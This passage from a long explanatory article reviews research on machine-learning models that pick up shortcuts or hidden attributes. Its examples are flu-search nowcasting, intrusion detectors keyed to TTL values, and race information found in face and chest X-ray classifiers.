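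*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar result with another constantly updated model. Adding Flu Trends data reduced the error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Some of the best-known critics of Flu Trends agreed that the approach could work. In *Twitter*, a letter to the journal Science, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote that the problems with Flu Trends were not inherent to the field.

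All these models still depend on Google's product. Yang and colleagues warn that any abrupt change to the search engine would affect ARGO, though they expect the model to recover quickly.

### After the service closed

Google adopted the same remedy for the 2014–15 season and began feeding CDC data into its model as the season went on. It closed the public service in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would instead give its search data to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital/Harvard, and to the CDC. Google told MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

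No single service replaced it. The CDC runs a yearly forecasting challenge called FluSight, where teams now predict hospital admissions for flu up to four weeks ahead, generally by combining several models. Many researchers use Google Trends, a public tool that scores a search's popularity over time from 0 to 100. For example, *Paediatric invasive group A streptococcal infections and associations with viral infections* (2025) used it to estimate the timing and relative size of flu epidemics in 15 European countries. Health agencies in some places have been slower to adopt it. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) notes that dengue surveillance models there do not widely use such data.

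Google Trends also changes without much warning. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, repeatedly downloaded figures for the same 161 flu-related terms across 52 locations. The share of values that were zero rose from 64% on 11 February 2024 to 84% two weeks later. Google reports a zero whenever searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody searched. The researchers suspect that Google changed its algorithm, because the share of zeros stayed high afterwards.

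They then tried to forecast US flu admissions one week ahead, over two seasons. Adding the raw search data to a model based on past admissions increased its squared error by 54% nationally. When they grouped similar terms, smoothed the series and removed long-term trends, the search data reduced the error by 58% instead. Grouping did most of the work, because several rare searches together can pass the privacy threshold. The average improvement across the states was smaller, at 24%, but statistically firmer. At national level, one of two significance tests found no clear difference. (Santillana and Yang also developed ARGO, so this is hardly an outside verdict on search data.)

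Most studies compare searches with official figures, which cover only people who seek care. In *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency instead used a survey that asked 111,752 people in England about their symptoms during the winter of 2023–24. They compared the growth rates of searches and symptoms. When the two were shifted in time to match as closely as possible, the correlation was 0.81 for sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath.

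Searches also lagged symptoms by 3 to 12 days. People may wait until they have been ill for a while before searching, or the researchers may have overestimated how long symptoms lasted, which would make the searches look later than they were. Even if the delay was real, searches could still be useful, because official figures also take time to arrive.

Choosing queries also remains an open problem. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) started with 42 flu-related terms, far fewer than Google's 50 million, and grouped them by how searches rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic. They reasoned that a pandemic helps separate searches prompted by illness from those prompted by worry. Some searches surged only when the news broke, while others rose again with the second wave of infections.

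Searches for one group of nine terms peaked early and then rose again, and they tracked flu cases well in later seasons. Models using these terms explained between 90% and 97% of the variation in flu cases, while random sets of nine terms averaged between 56% and 81%. The group outperformed more than 90% of the random sets in five of six test periods, but only about 60% in the sixth.

Mesquita and colleagues also tried choosing search terms by their correlation with flu, as Google had done. This sometimes gave better predictions than their nine terms. But the number of terms needed for the best fit in training ranged from 34 in one period to just one, "influenza a", in others.

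## Network intrusion detectors that learned the test network instead of the attack

Network intrusion detectors learn from recorded traffic, in which the attacks may all come from one machine or one afternoon. A detector can then learn to recognize the machine or the time instead of the attack. Google's flu program had a similar problem, because some of the searches it matched to flu followed the winter instead.

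### How researchers record an attack

Real network traffic is hard to learn from because much of it is private or encrypted, and often nobody knows for certain which connections were attacks. Researchers therefore often build a test network, run ordinary programs on some machines and attack tools on others, and record the traffic. They can then label it easily because they know which machines were attacking.

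A program summarizes each connection, called a flow, as a list of numbers, such as its duration and the average size of its packets (the small units in which networks send data). Each flow's label depends on which machine sent the traffic, so any other difference between the machines also predicts the label, in both the training and held-out flows.

The time-to-live value (TTL) in every packet's header is a good example. The sender's operating system sets it, commonly to 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router along the way lowers it by one. A router discards a packet whose TTL reaches zero, which stops lost packets from circulating forever. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 63 probably left a Linux machine one router away. The TTL therefore helps identify the sender's operating system and distance, but it doesn't show whether the sender is guessing passwords.

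### A small tree that imitates a large model

To find such cues, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee. It takes a trained model and produces a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the TTL at most 63?". The tree is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates a complicated one. With the suggested settings, Trustee works as follows:

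1. Run the original model on the dataset and record its answers.
2. Train a tree on a random sample, using the model's answers as the target instead of the true labels.
3. Find test cases where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data so that later trees see more of them.
4. After 50 rounds, keep the tree that best matches the model, and cut it down to the ten branches that sort the most flows.
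5. Repeat the whole process ten times and output the tree that agrees most with the others.

Fidelity is the degree to which the tree matches the model. For classifiers, Trustee measures it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For fidelity, the tree's answer counts as correct if it matches the model's. If the model and the tree each flag 50 flows, and 48 of them are the same, then precision, recall and fidelity are all 0.96, even if none of those flows was an attack.

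### What the trees exposed

Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models and found at least signs of a problem in each. They could use only models with public code and data, so they caution that the seven don't represent the field.

One such detector was nPrintML, trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of recorded attacks. It treated each bit of the packet headers as a separate input, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999. The first splits in its decision tree tested two bits of the time to live (TTL), a header field whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system and which drops by one at each router. In the recording, normal traffic came from machines inside the network and attacks came from outside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, but a Windows machine sent the DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

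Binary arithmetic shows why two bits are enough. This table assumes that outside packets had passed two routers and inside packets none:

| Sender | TTL | In binary | Bit worth 64 | Bit worth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, Linux | 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside, Windows | 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside, Linux | 62 | 00111110 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside, Windows | 126 | 01111110 | 1 | 1 |

The bit worth 32 separates outside packets from inside packets. Among outside packets, the bit worth 64 separates Windows from Linux, which also separates the DDoS attacks from the other attacks.

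The researchers kept removing prominent inputs, including the TTL, and retraining the model until only the bits of one optional header field remained. The F1 was still 0.990. They also tested the original model on university campus traffic labelled by a rule-based detector. Its average F1 was 0.28, and it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It detected 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers. Most port scans in its training data consisted of a single packet, and the model had apparently learned to detect the absence of a second packet.

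Another of the seven models, trained on the same collection, was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back pieces of its memory. The first split in its surrogate tree was whether the server's largest reply exceeded about 12,000 bytes, a sensible sign of this attack. But the attack tool had also kept its connections open between requests, which produced unusually long gaps. When the researchers launched 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after the reply, the model missed all of them.

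### Three recordings of the same attack

If a tree exposes a shortcut, developers can record new traffic in which the cue no longer works. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues built a platform that makes such recordings easier to repeat (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). They tested the approach on password guessing against a web server, using more than 40 small computers across the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some of the computers logged in with valid passwords, while others ran Patator, a password-guessing tool.

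The researchers trained four types of model on the campus traffic, then tested them on traffic between commercial cloud data centres. They did this three times, each time with a new campus recording:

| F1 score | First recording | Second recording | Third recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, all four models | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Cloud, simple neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
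| Cloud, gradient-boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Cloud, random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Cloud, TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

After the first recording, the trees Trustee produced for all four models first split on whether the TTL was at most 63. Nearly all the campus computers that sent normal traffic had the same TTL because the campus network is flat. Normal cloud traffic arrived with other TTL values, and the models misclassified it as an attack.

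For the second recording, the researchers used a more varied mix of computers. The trees now began with the window size in the server's first reply, which is the number of bytes the server is ready to accept. An overloaded server may accept less, whether it is under attack or just popular, so Beltiukov and colleagues judged this to be another shortcut.

For the third, they made the attack tool open a new connection for every guess, which slowed it down, and they added a greater amount and variety of normal traffic. The trees now relied mainly on packet sizes and how much they varied. That makes sense for password guessing, in which a program repeatedly sends nearly the same request. Scores rose sharply in the cloud and fell somewhat on campus, as one would expect when models lose a cue that worked only on campus.

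Collecting more data in the same way did not have this effect. When the researchers doubled the first recording, cloud scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. Deleting the suspicious input, the window size, worked better, but not reliably. Models trained on the second recording without it scored between 0.58 and 0.91, and the two neural networks gained far more than the two tree-based models.

The final scores are probably slightly too high. The researchers had seen the cloud results after each recording and cited them as one reason for treating the window size as a shortcut, so the cloud was no longer a fresh test. They had also used the same attack tool on both networks. When they switched to Hydra, a different password-guessing program, F1 dropped to between 0.81 and 0.87. Retraining on both tools raised it to between 0.91 and 0.96. New recordings remove only the shortcuts that someone has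 noticed, and attackers can still use tools that are missing from the recordings.

### Explaining one flow at a time

Beltiukov and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular local explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to the model's output for a single flow. Both methods ranked the TTL as the most important input for each of 100 random flows from the first recording.

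The researchers call this "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of a shortcut. The rankings showed that the TTL mattered, but not what rule the model applied to it or how much of the traffic that rule could sort by itself. An input can rank first in every flow even when the model's output also depends on several others. The tree, by contrast, gave one threshold and the share of attacks on each side of it. Jacobs and colleagues add that local explanations can mislead, depending on which cases someone picks. Still, both methods identified the right input here, and an engineer who saw the TTL rank first 100 times out of 100 would have good reason to investigate.

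### What a clean tree does not prove

The trees from the third recording contained no obvious shortcut, but Beltiukov and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the models had none, and the earlier Trustee study shows why.

One of its seven cases was a neural network that detects whether a connection uses a VPN, a kind of encrypted tunnel. Trustee reproduced all of the network's decisions with a decision tree of three tests, each on a single byte. These bytes differed between the two groups for a reason unrelated to VPNs. About 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, so the same position held different kinds of data in each group.

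Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of the other group. If the model had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 stayed at 0.955. The score dropped only when they altered whole ranges of bytes, reaching 0.398 once they had changed the first 128. The missing header had shifted many bytes, and the model could use others after those three were overwritten. A fidelity of 1 shows that the tree and the model give the same answers on the data at hand, but they may use different features to reach them.

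The Heartbleed tree has the same weakness. The 1,000 new attacks drew replies about as large as the old ones did, so the tree's first split should have caught them, but the random forest that the tree approximates detected none of them.

Trustee's pruning could also easily hide a shortcut that affects one rare attack. The full Heartbleed tree had 899 nodes, and the readable version kept only the three branches that sorted the most traffic. Reading a model's internals or probing its representation may reveal cues that a tree omits, but people still have to decide which cues are legitimate.

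That judgement is hard when a cue looks reasonable. Without the poor cloud scores, a reviewer might have accepted the window size as a sign of an overloaded server. An explanation can also omit exactly what a reviewer would object to, so a tree can expose a shortcut but can't show that a model has none. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed experts different explanations of a model that used race and gender. Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual model trusted it, but experts who saw explanations without race and gender were very likely to trust it.

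### Equal scores, different detectors

All four models trained on the first campus recording relied on the TTL, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the problem. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, meaning that relying on the wrong cue improves performance on the training data, so models trained on that data tend to share the same defect. The kidney monitor had a different problem, underspecification, in which models with equal scores can have different defects.

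The researchers also illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this rate, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

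Neural networks can diverge in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found a similar divergence among detectors for industrial equipment. They trained four small models on one network's traffic, and all four had an F1 of about 0.97 on that network. Two of them, a decision tree and a neural network, disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test cases. On a second network, the tree classified 45% of cases correctly and the neural network 63%. Another of the neural networks, retrained with five different seeds, had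 almost the same score on the first network each time, but its F1 on the second averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

None of the four models was useful on the other two networks. Their F1 was between 0.18 and 0.28 on the second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on the third. Attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic on the third network, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.136, slightly higher than any of the models. But the models were at a disadvantage because they had only 16 coarse inputs, chosen to be available in all three datasets, though the third dataset lacked four of them.

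### Newer datasets, similar shortcuts

Newer datasets have flaws similar to those of CIC-IDS-2017. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million flows published the same year. Its creators had recorded each type of attack in a separate period. A single computer had sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding those from one type of attack that diverts traffic through the attacker's machine.

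Roy and Minu first trained models only on traffic behavior, such as volume and timing within a flow. The best had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal traffic) of about 92.6%. When they added the date and time, one tree-based model reached 99.3%, and its recall for the traffic-diverting attack rose from 36% to 99.5%. They had held out whole recordings to make the test stricter, but those came from the same periods as the training recordings, so the models could still use timestamps to tell attacks from normal traffic.

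A linear model could not use this shortcut. Its output can only rise or fall steadily as time passes, so it cannot single out one afternoon, and the timestamps did not improve its score. Deleting all machine addresses, including the attacker's, changed the tree-based model's score by only 0.3 points, so a model may not depend on an obvious shortcut even when the data contain one.

The average does not show that some models missed one attack entirely. In DNS beaconing, malware contacts its controller through what look like ordinary lookups of website names. Models given all inputs except timestamps caught at most 28% of these flows, and models limited to traffic behaviour caught none. Roy and Minu think the first group had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the second group had 20 inputs removed at once, so the address may not fully explain the difference.

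Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each field in the raw traffic is associated with the label. Experts then judge whether the strongest associations are relevant to the task. The method avoids the weaknesses of surrogate trees, but it cannot show which cues a particular model will use. It also checks fields one at a time, so it could miss two fields that reveal the label only in combination.

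The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) recommends removing a suspicious field or replacing it with broad categories, then checking whether the spurious correlation is gone. That check is important because models can rely on the broad categories too, as Hakim and colleagues' models did. The researchers had replaced port numbers, which direct traffic to a particular program on a machine, with four broad groups because exact ports are a known shortcut. The decision tree's most important input was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but in less than 0.5% on each of the other two.

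They also tried retraining the models with data from the second network. With 14,805 labelled examples, the decision tree's F1 score on that network rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One of the neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data they tried. However, they rebuilt the tree from the old and new data together, but adjusted the neural networks using only the new data.

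## Classifiers that learn race, age and identity while doing another task

The intrusion detectors failed because their scores depended on cues unrelated to attacks. A network can also hold information that its score may not depend on, as the kidney monitor did with the time of day. If that information is a person's race or identity, it matters even when the network doesn't use it, because someone else could.

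Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this overlearning. A model overlearns when, in training for a simple objective, it also learns to recognise attributes that are not part of that objective and are sensitive for privacy or bias reasons.

### A gender classifier that separates races

Song and Shmatikov treat a network as two parts: an encoder that turns an input, x, into a representation, z, and a classifier that turns z into a prediction. Engineers sometimes split a network between the two to protect privacy. The encoder runs on a phone, which sends z to a company's server instead of the photo. This protects people only if little besides the prediction can be inferred from z.

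To test this, the researchers trained a small network to predict gender from more than 23,000 face photos, each shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. They then ran faces labelled by race through the trained encoder and trained a probe to predict race from z. The network predicted gender correctly for 90.38% of test faces, and the probe predicted race correctly for 62.18%. Always guessing the largest racial group would have been correct for 42.52%.

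Gender and race were almost unrelated in these photos, so race could not have helped the network much as a stand-in for gender. Song and Shmatikov found the same pattern in other kinds of data:

| Task of the network | Accuracy | Attribute the probe predicts | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 98.8% | Which of 500 people it is | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 91.4% | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
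| Age of a tweet's author | 76.2% | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Mortality risk from medical records | 84.3% | Patient's age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Guessing is a weak baseline because a face photo already shows the person's race. A probe that beats guessing shows only that the encoder kept some of that information, and training for gender may not have made race any easier to detect.

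Another of their experiments addresses this better. They retrained the networks to predict the sensitive attribute, using a small set of labelled examples (2% to 10% of the original amount of data), and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same examples. The retrained gender network beat the new one at identifying people by 7 to 15 percentage points, so training for gender had produced features useful for recognising individuals. Retraining gave no consistent advantage on the medical records.

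Song and Shmatikov suspect that the explanation lies in the early layers of a network, which compute simple visual features. They compared networks trained to recognize gender with networks trained to recognize race or identity, and found that their early layers became very similar early in training. If a network needs general facial features to tell men from women, those features will also be useful for many other tasks.

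The researchers trained four more versions of the gender network, each on faces of a single race. The probe's accuracy on race was 61.95% for the network trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces. The probe identified race about as accurately from these networks as from the original, even though each had been trained on only one race.

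### Training a network to hide an attribute

An obvious response is to train the encoder to hide race, which researchers call censoring the representation. The usual method adds a third network, the discriminator D, which works as a probe during training. The encoder E and the classifier C train against it:

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ · log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)], where z = E(x)

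Here s is the attribute to hide (race) and y is the label for the task (gender). The term p(s | z) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the person's true race after seeing z, and p(y | z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true gender. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize the expression, which it can do only by predicting race more accurately. It adjusts the encoder and classifier to minimize the expression by making race harder to predict and gender easier. The number γ sets the weight given to hiding race.

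Suppose that for one face the classifier assigns the true gender a probability of 0.90 and the discriminator assigns the true race 0.60. With γ = 1 and natural logarithms, the expression is −0.51 + 0.11, or about −0.41. If a change to the encoder cut these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.30, the expression would fall to −1.20 + 0.16, or −1.04. Training lowers the expression, so it would favor this change, which hides race but makes gender prediction a little less accurate. With γ = 0.05, the same change would raise the expression from 0.08 to 0.10, so training would not favor it.

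Song and Shmatikov censored their networks with γ = 1 and then trained a fresh probe on each. They also built an attack called de-censoring, which works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a separate network openly on the sensitive attribute, using labelled examples.
2. The attacker runs the same examples through both networks, which gives a censored and an uncensored representation of each.
3. A small network learns to convert the censored representation into the uncensored one, by minimising the squared distance between them.
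4. A probe learns to predict the attribute from the converted representation.

| Task (hidden attribute) | Task accuracy, before and after censoring | Probe, before | Probe, after | Probe, after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (race) | 90.4%, 90.2% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Gender (identity) | 98.8%, 97.9% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor (kind of scene) | 91.4%, 90.8% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
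| Age of author (author) | 76.2%, 58.0% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Mortality risk (age) | 84.3%, 80.2% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

Censoring race barely reduced the gender classifier's performance and removed almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing. De-censoring then restored most of the lost advantage. The de-censoring attack predicted identity better from the censored network than the plain probe had from the uncensored one. Censoring lowered the tweet classifier's accuracy on its own task by 18 points, but the people who wrote the tweets remained nearly as easy to identify.

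Raising γ did not solve the problem, and in the race experiment it made the probe more accurate. One likely reason censoring leaks is that the encoder is trained against only one discriminator. It can encode the information in a form that this discriminator detects poorly but a later probe or conversion step may recover.

A different method avoids the contest by maximising I(z, y) − β · I(z, x) − λ · I(z, s), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This rewards a representation z for what it reveals about the task y and penalises it for what it reveals about the sensitive attribute s and about the input x in general. The method hid identity much better, cutting the probe's accuracy from 33.7% to 10.6% while accuracy on gender stayed at 97.7%. But the accuracy of a network trained to recognise people in photos fell from 77% to 30%.

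Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier ones uncensored, and an attacker who has the whole network can build on any of them. Song and Shmatikov therefore tried censoring the early layers of the gender network. With γ = 1, this lowered accuracy on gender by between 20 and 45 points. A milder setting on the first layer lowered it by only 1.7 points and removed nearly all the advantage of retraining the network to identify people. They conclude that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks. Their results fit that view, but the result with the milder setting suggests that careful tuning can sometimes reduce overlearning substantially.

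### Attributes nobody listed

These censoring methods all need a list of attributes to hide and labelled examples from which the discriminator can learn to predict each attribute. In the network trained only on White faces, every race label would be the same, so the discriminator would have nothing to learn and the encoder would not be trained to hide race. Yet the probe still found race in that network. The methods also can't target an attribute that nobody thought of or has labels for.

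Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, tried to suppress unintended capabilities without listing them in advance. They trained a network to recognise simple shapes in computer-generated images, and found that its representation could also be used to predict each shape's size (97% accuracy), its position (almost 100%) and whether the background was black, white or coloured (92%). They then added a branch trained to predict random labels, redrawn for every batch of images, and trained the encoder to make that branch fail. Accuracy on the background fell to 33%, which is chance for three classes, although the network had never received labels for the background.

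It isn't obvious why this works, since nothing in an image predicts a random label. The benefit also varied between collections of real faces. Panwar and colleagues rate a network on a scale where 1 means that it performs its own task perfectly and reveals none of the other attributes they tested. Random labels raised the rating from 0.75 to 0.91 on a collection labelled for gender and pose, but only from 0.785 to 0.786 on one labelled for gender and age. The researchers chose in advance which attributes to check, so their tests cannot show that the network had stopped revealing others.

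### Race in chest X-rays

People can see race and age in a face, so it is not very surprising that a network retains them. It is more surprising with chest X-rays, because radiologists widely assumed that these do not reveal race. X-rays are diagnostic images, not monitoring records, but researchers have tested them for hidden attributes more thoroughly than almost any monitoring data. Monitoring data may well raise the same issue, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

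Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks directly to recognise race. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in Boston, at Stanford and at Emory University in Atlanta. The labels were the patients' own descriptions of their race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. The AUROC for recognising Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on images from the other two. Networks trained on other types of image scored lower, at 0.81 for mammograms and 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from new hospitals.

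Gichoya and colleagues wrote that human experts generally could not do this, but did not report a test. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which three radiologists, each with over ten years of chest imaging experience, viewed 480 chest X-rays and judged each patient's sex, age group and race. They identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only slightly better than by guessing. A probe on CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their written reports, identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

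The comparison was not quite even, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no training in the task. People might improve with practice. But in ordinary work, a radiologist checking a model's output would have no way to notice that it depended on race.

### Looking for the signal

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out which features networks use to predict race from medical images, and mostly ruled out candidates. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61 for mammograms, and a patient's recorded diseases reached at most 0.61 for chest X-rays. Age, sex, disease and build combined reached 0.65. Networks still had an AUROC of about 0.95 after the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density. The networks did equally well on patients whose X-rays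 showed no disease.

Next they degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and the networks' performance dropped only when the images were badly blurred. A high-pass filter does the opposite, and networks trained on its output still recognised race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. When the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the networks still did slightly better than chance.

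*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the cropping tests in detail. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from all others. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Keeping only one square gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Because almost every part of the image contains usable information, a marker in one corner cannot be the only source.

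Differences between hospitals or machines also seem an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race. The AUROC fell to 0.75, however, when Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain part of the drop, but disease could matter more than the other tests suggest. The researchers accept that a combination of known factors might explain some of the performance.

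By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution, but race was harder to predict and those predictions did not carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups. The mechanism may therefore depend on the type of image, and nobody in these studies has identified it for chest X-rays.

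### Encoding an attribute and using it

If a network can learn to recognise race from X-rays, the X-rays contain information about race. But a network trained to find disease may not retain that information, and even if it does, race may not affect the diagnosis.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays and then probed it for information about race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. These scores are well below those of networks trained to predict race, but far above chance. The researchers concluded that such models are likely to pick up cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

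Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that the probe cannot support the last step. To see why, imagine a network whose representation has just two numbers, a and b. Patients 1 and 2 are ill, and patients 1 and 3 belong to group X:

| Patient | Ill? | Group | a | b | Score a + b | Probe a − b | Score 1.5a + 0.5b |
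|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | X | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | yes | Y | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | no | X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | no | Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

If the final layer adds the two numbers, both ill patients score 4 and both healthy patients score 2, whatever their group. A probe that subtracts b from a still identifies the group every time. Suppose illness was more common in group X in the training data, and the final layer has learned to weight a more heavily, as in the last column. The ill patient from group Y now gets the same score as the healthy patient from group X. The probe's result stays the same because it depends only on a and b, not on how the final layer combines them.

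Glocker and colleagues describe a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. Even the size of the probe's score does not show whether the model uses the attribute, since the score was perfect in both versions of the example.

The probe may not even show much about the effects of training for disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed six foundation models for whether a patient was Black or White, and found AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90. Four of the six had trained only on everyday pictures. General visual features evidently retain information about race from the image, as they did in the gender classifier.

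### What unequal errors can show

If a model used race as a shortcut, its errors would probably differ between racial groups. Glocker and colleagues looked for this in two of the three X-ray collections that Gichoya and colleagues used. They set the threshold for reporting "no finding" so that the model wrongly cleared 20% of patients overall who had a finding. Among Black patients, the figure was 23% in the Stanford collection and 25% in the Boston one.

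But Black patients in these collections were younger on average, and disease rates differed between groups. Glocker and colleagues therefore redrew the test sets so the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The figures for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%. A model trained on one collection and tested on the other also showed much the same differences as a model trained on the test collection. Both results suggest that the make-up of the test set produced most of this gap.

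Another gap remained after the test set was redrawn. The Stanford model had detected pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in 71% of Black patients and 77% of White patients who had it, and the redrawn test set changed these rates to 72% and 78%. Even a gap caused by differences in the test population matters to patients whom the model wrongly clears, since hospitals have mixed populations too.

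In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They measured how well a probe could read the attribute from each model and how far apart the groups' error rates were. Models that encoded the attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in those predicting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in those predicting a collapsed lung.

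They take this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts. It is better evidence than a single probe because it links encoding to a difference in results. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a similar test, which checks whether fairness changes with how strongly a model encodes an attribute. But a correlation across models could have other explanations, such as a training setting that increases both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Age is also a difficult case because older people have more disease, and the visible effects of disease overlap with those of ageing.

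Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried methods that remove group information or give more weight to neglected groups. One model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the methods closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But the benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less about demographics were often the fairest at other hospitals, so a probe may help developers choose between models even though it can't show what information any one of them uses.

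### Removing the attribute and measuring the loss

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether a classifier uses such attributes. They linked X-rays of 60,518 patients from the Boston collection to hospital records, which gave them 24 attributes, including 20 diseases. They ran each image through a frozen foundation model. For each attribute, they fitted a straight-line relationship between the attribute and every number in the resulting representation, and subtracted it. They then retrained a simple classifier on what was left and measured how much worse it had become at detecting ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

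| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average AUROC lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to read made almost no difference, while removing one that was harder to read made the most. The loss depended on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in patients. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares how common a finding is among people with and without the attribute, and it accounted for about half of the variation in the losses. Age is easy to read and closely associated with many findings, and removing it led to a loss of 0.012.

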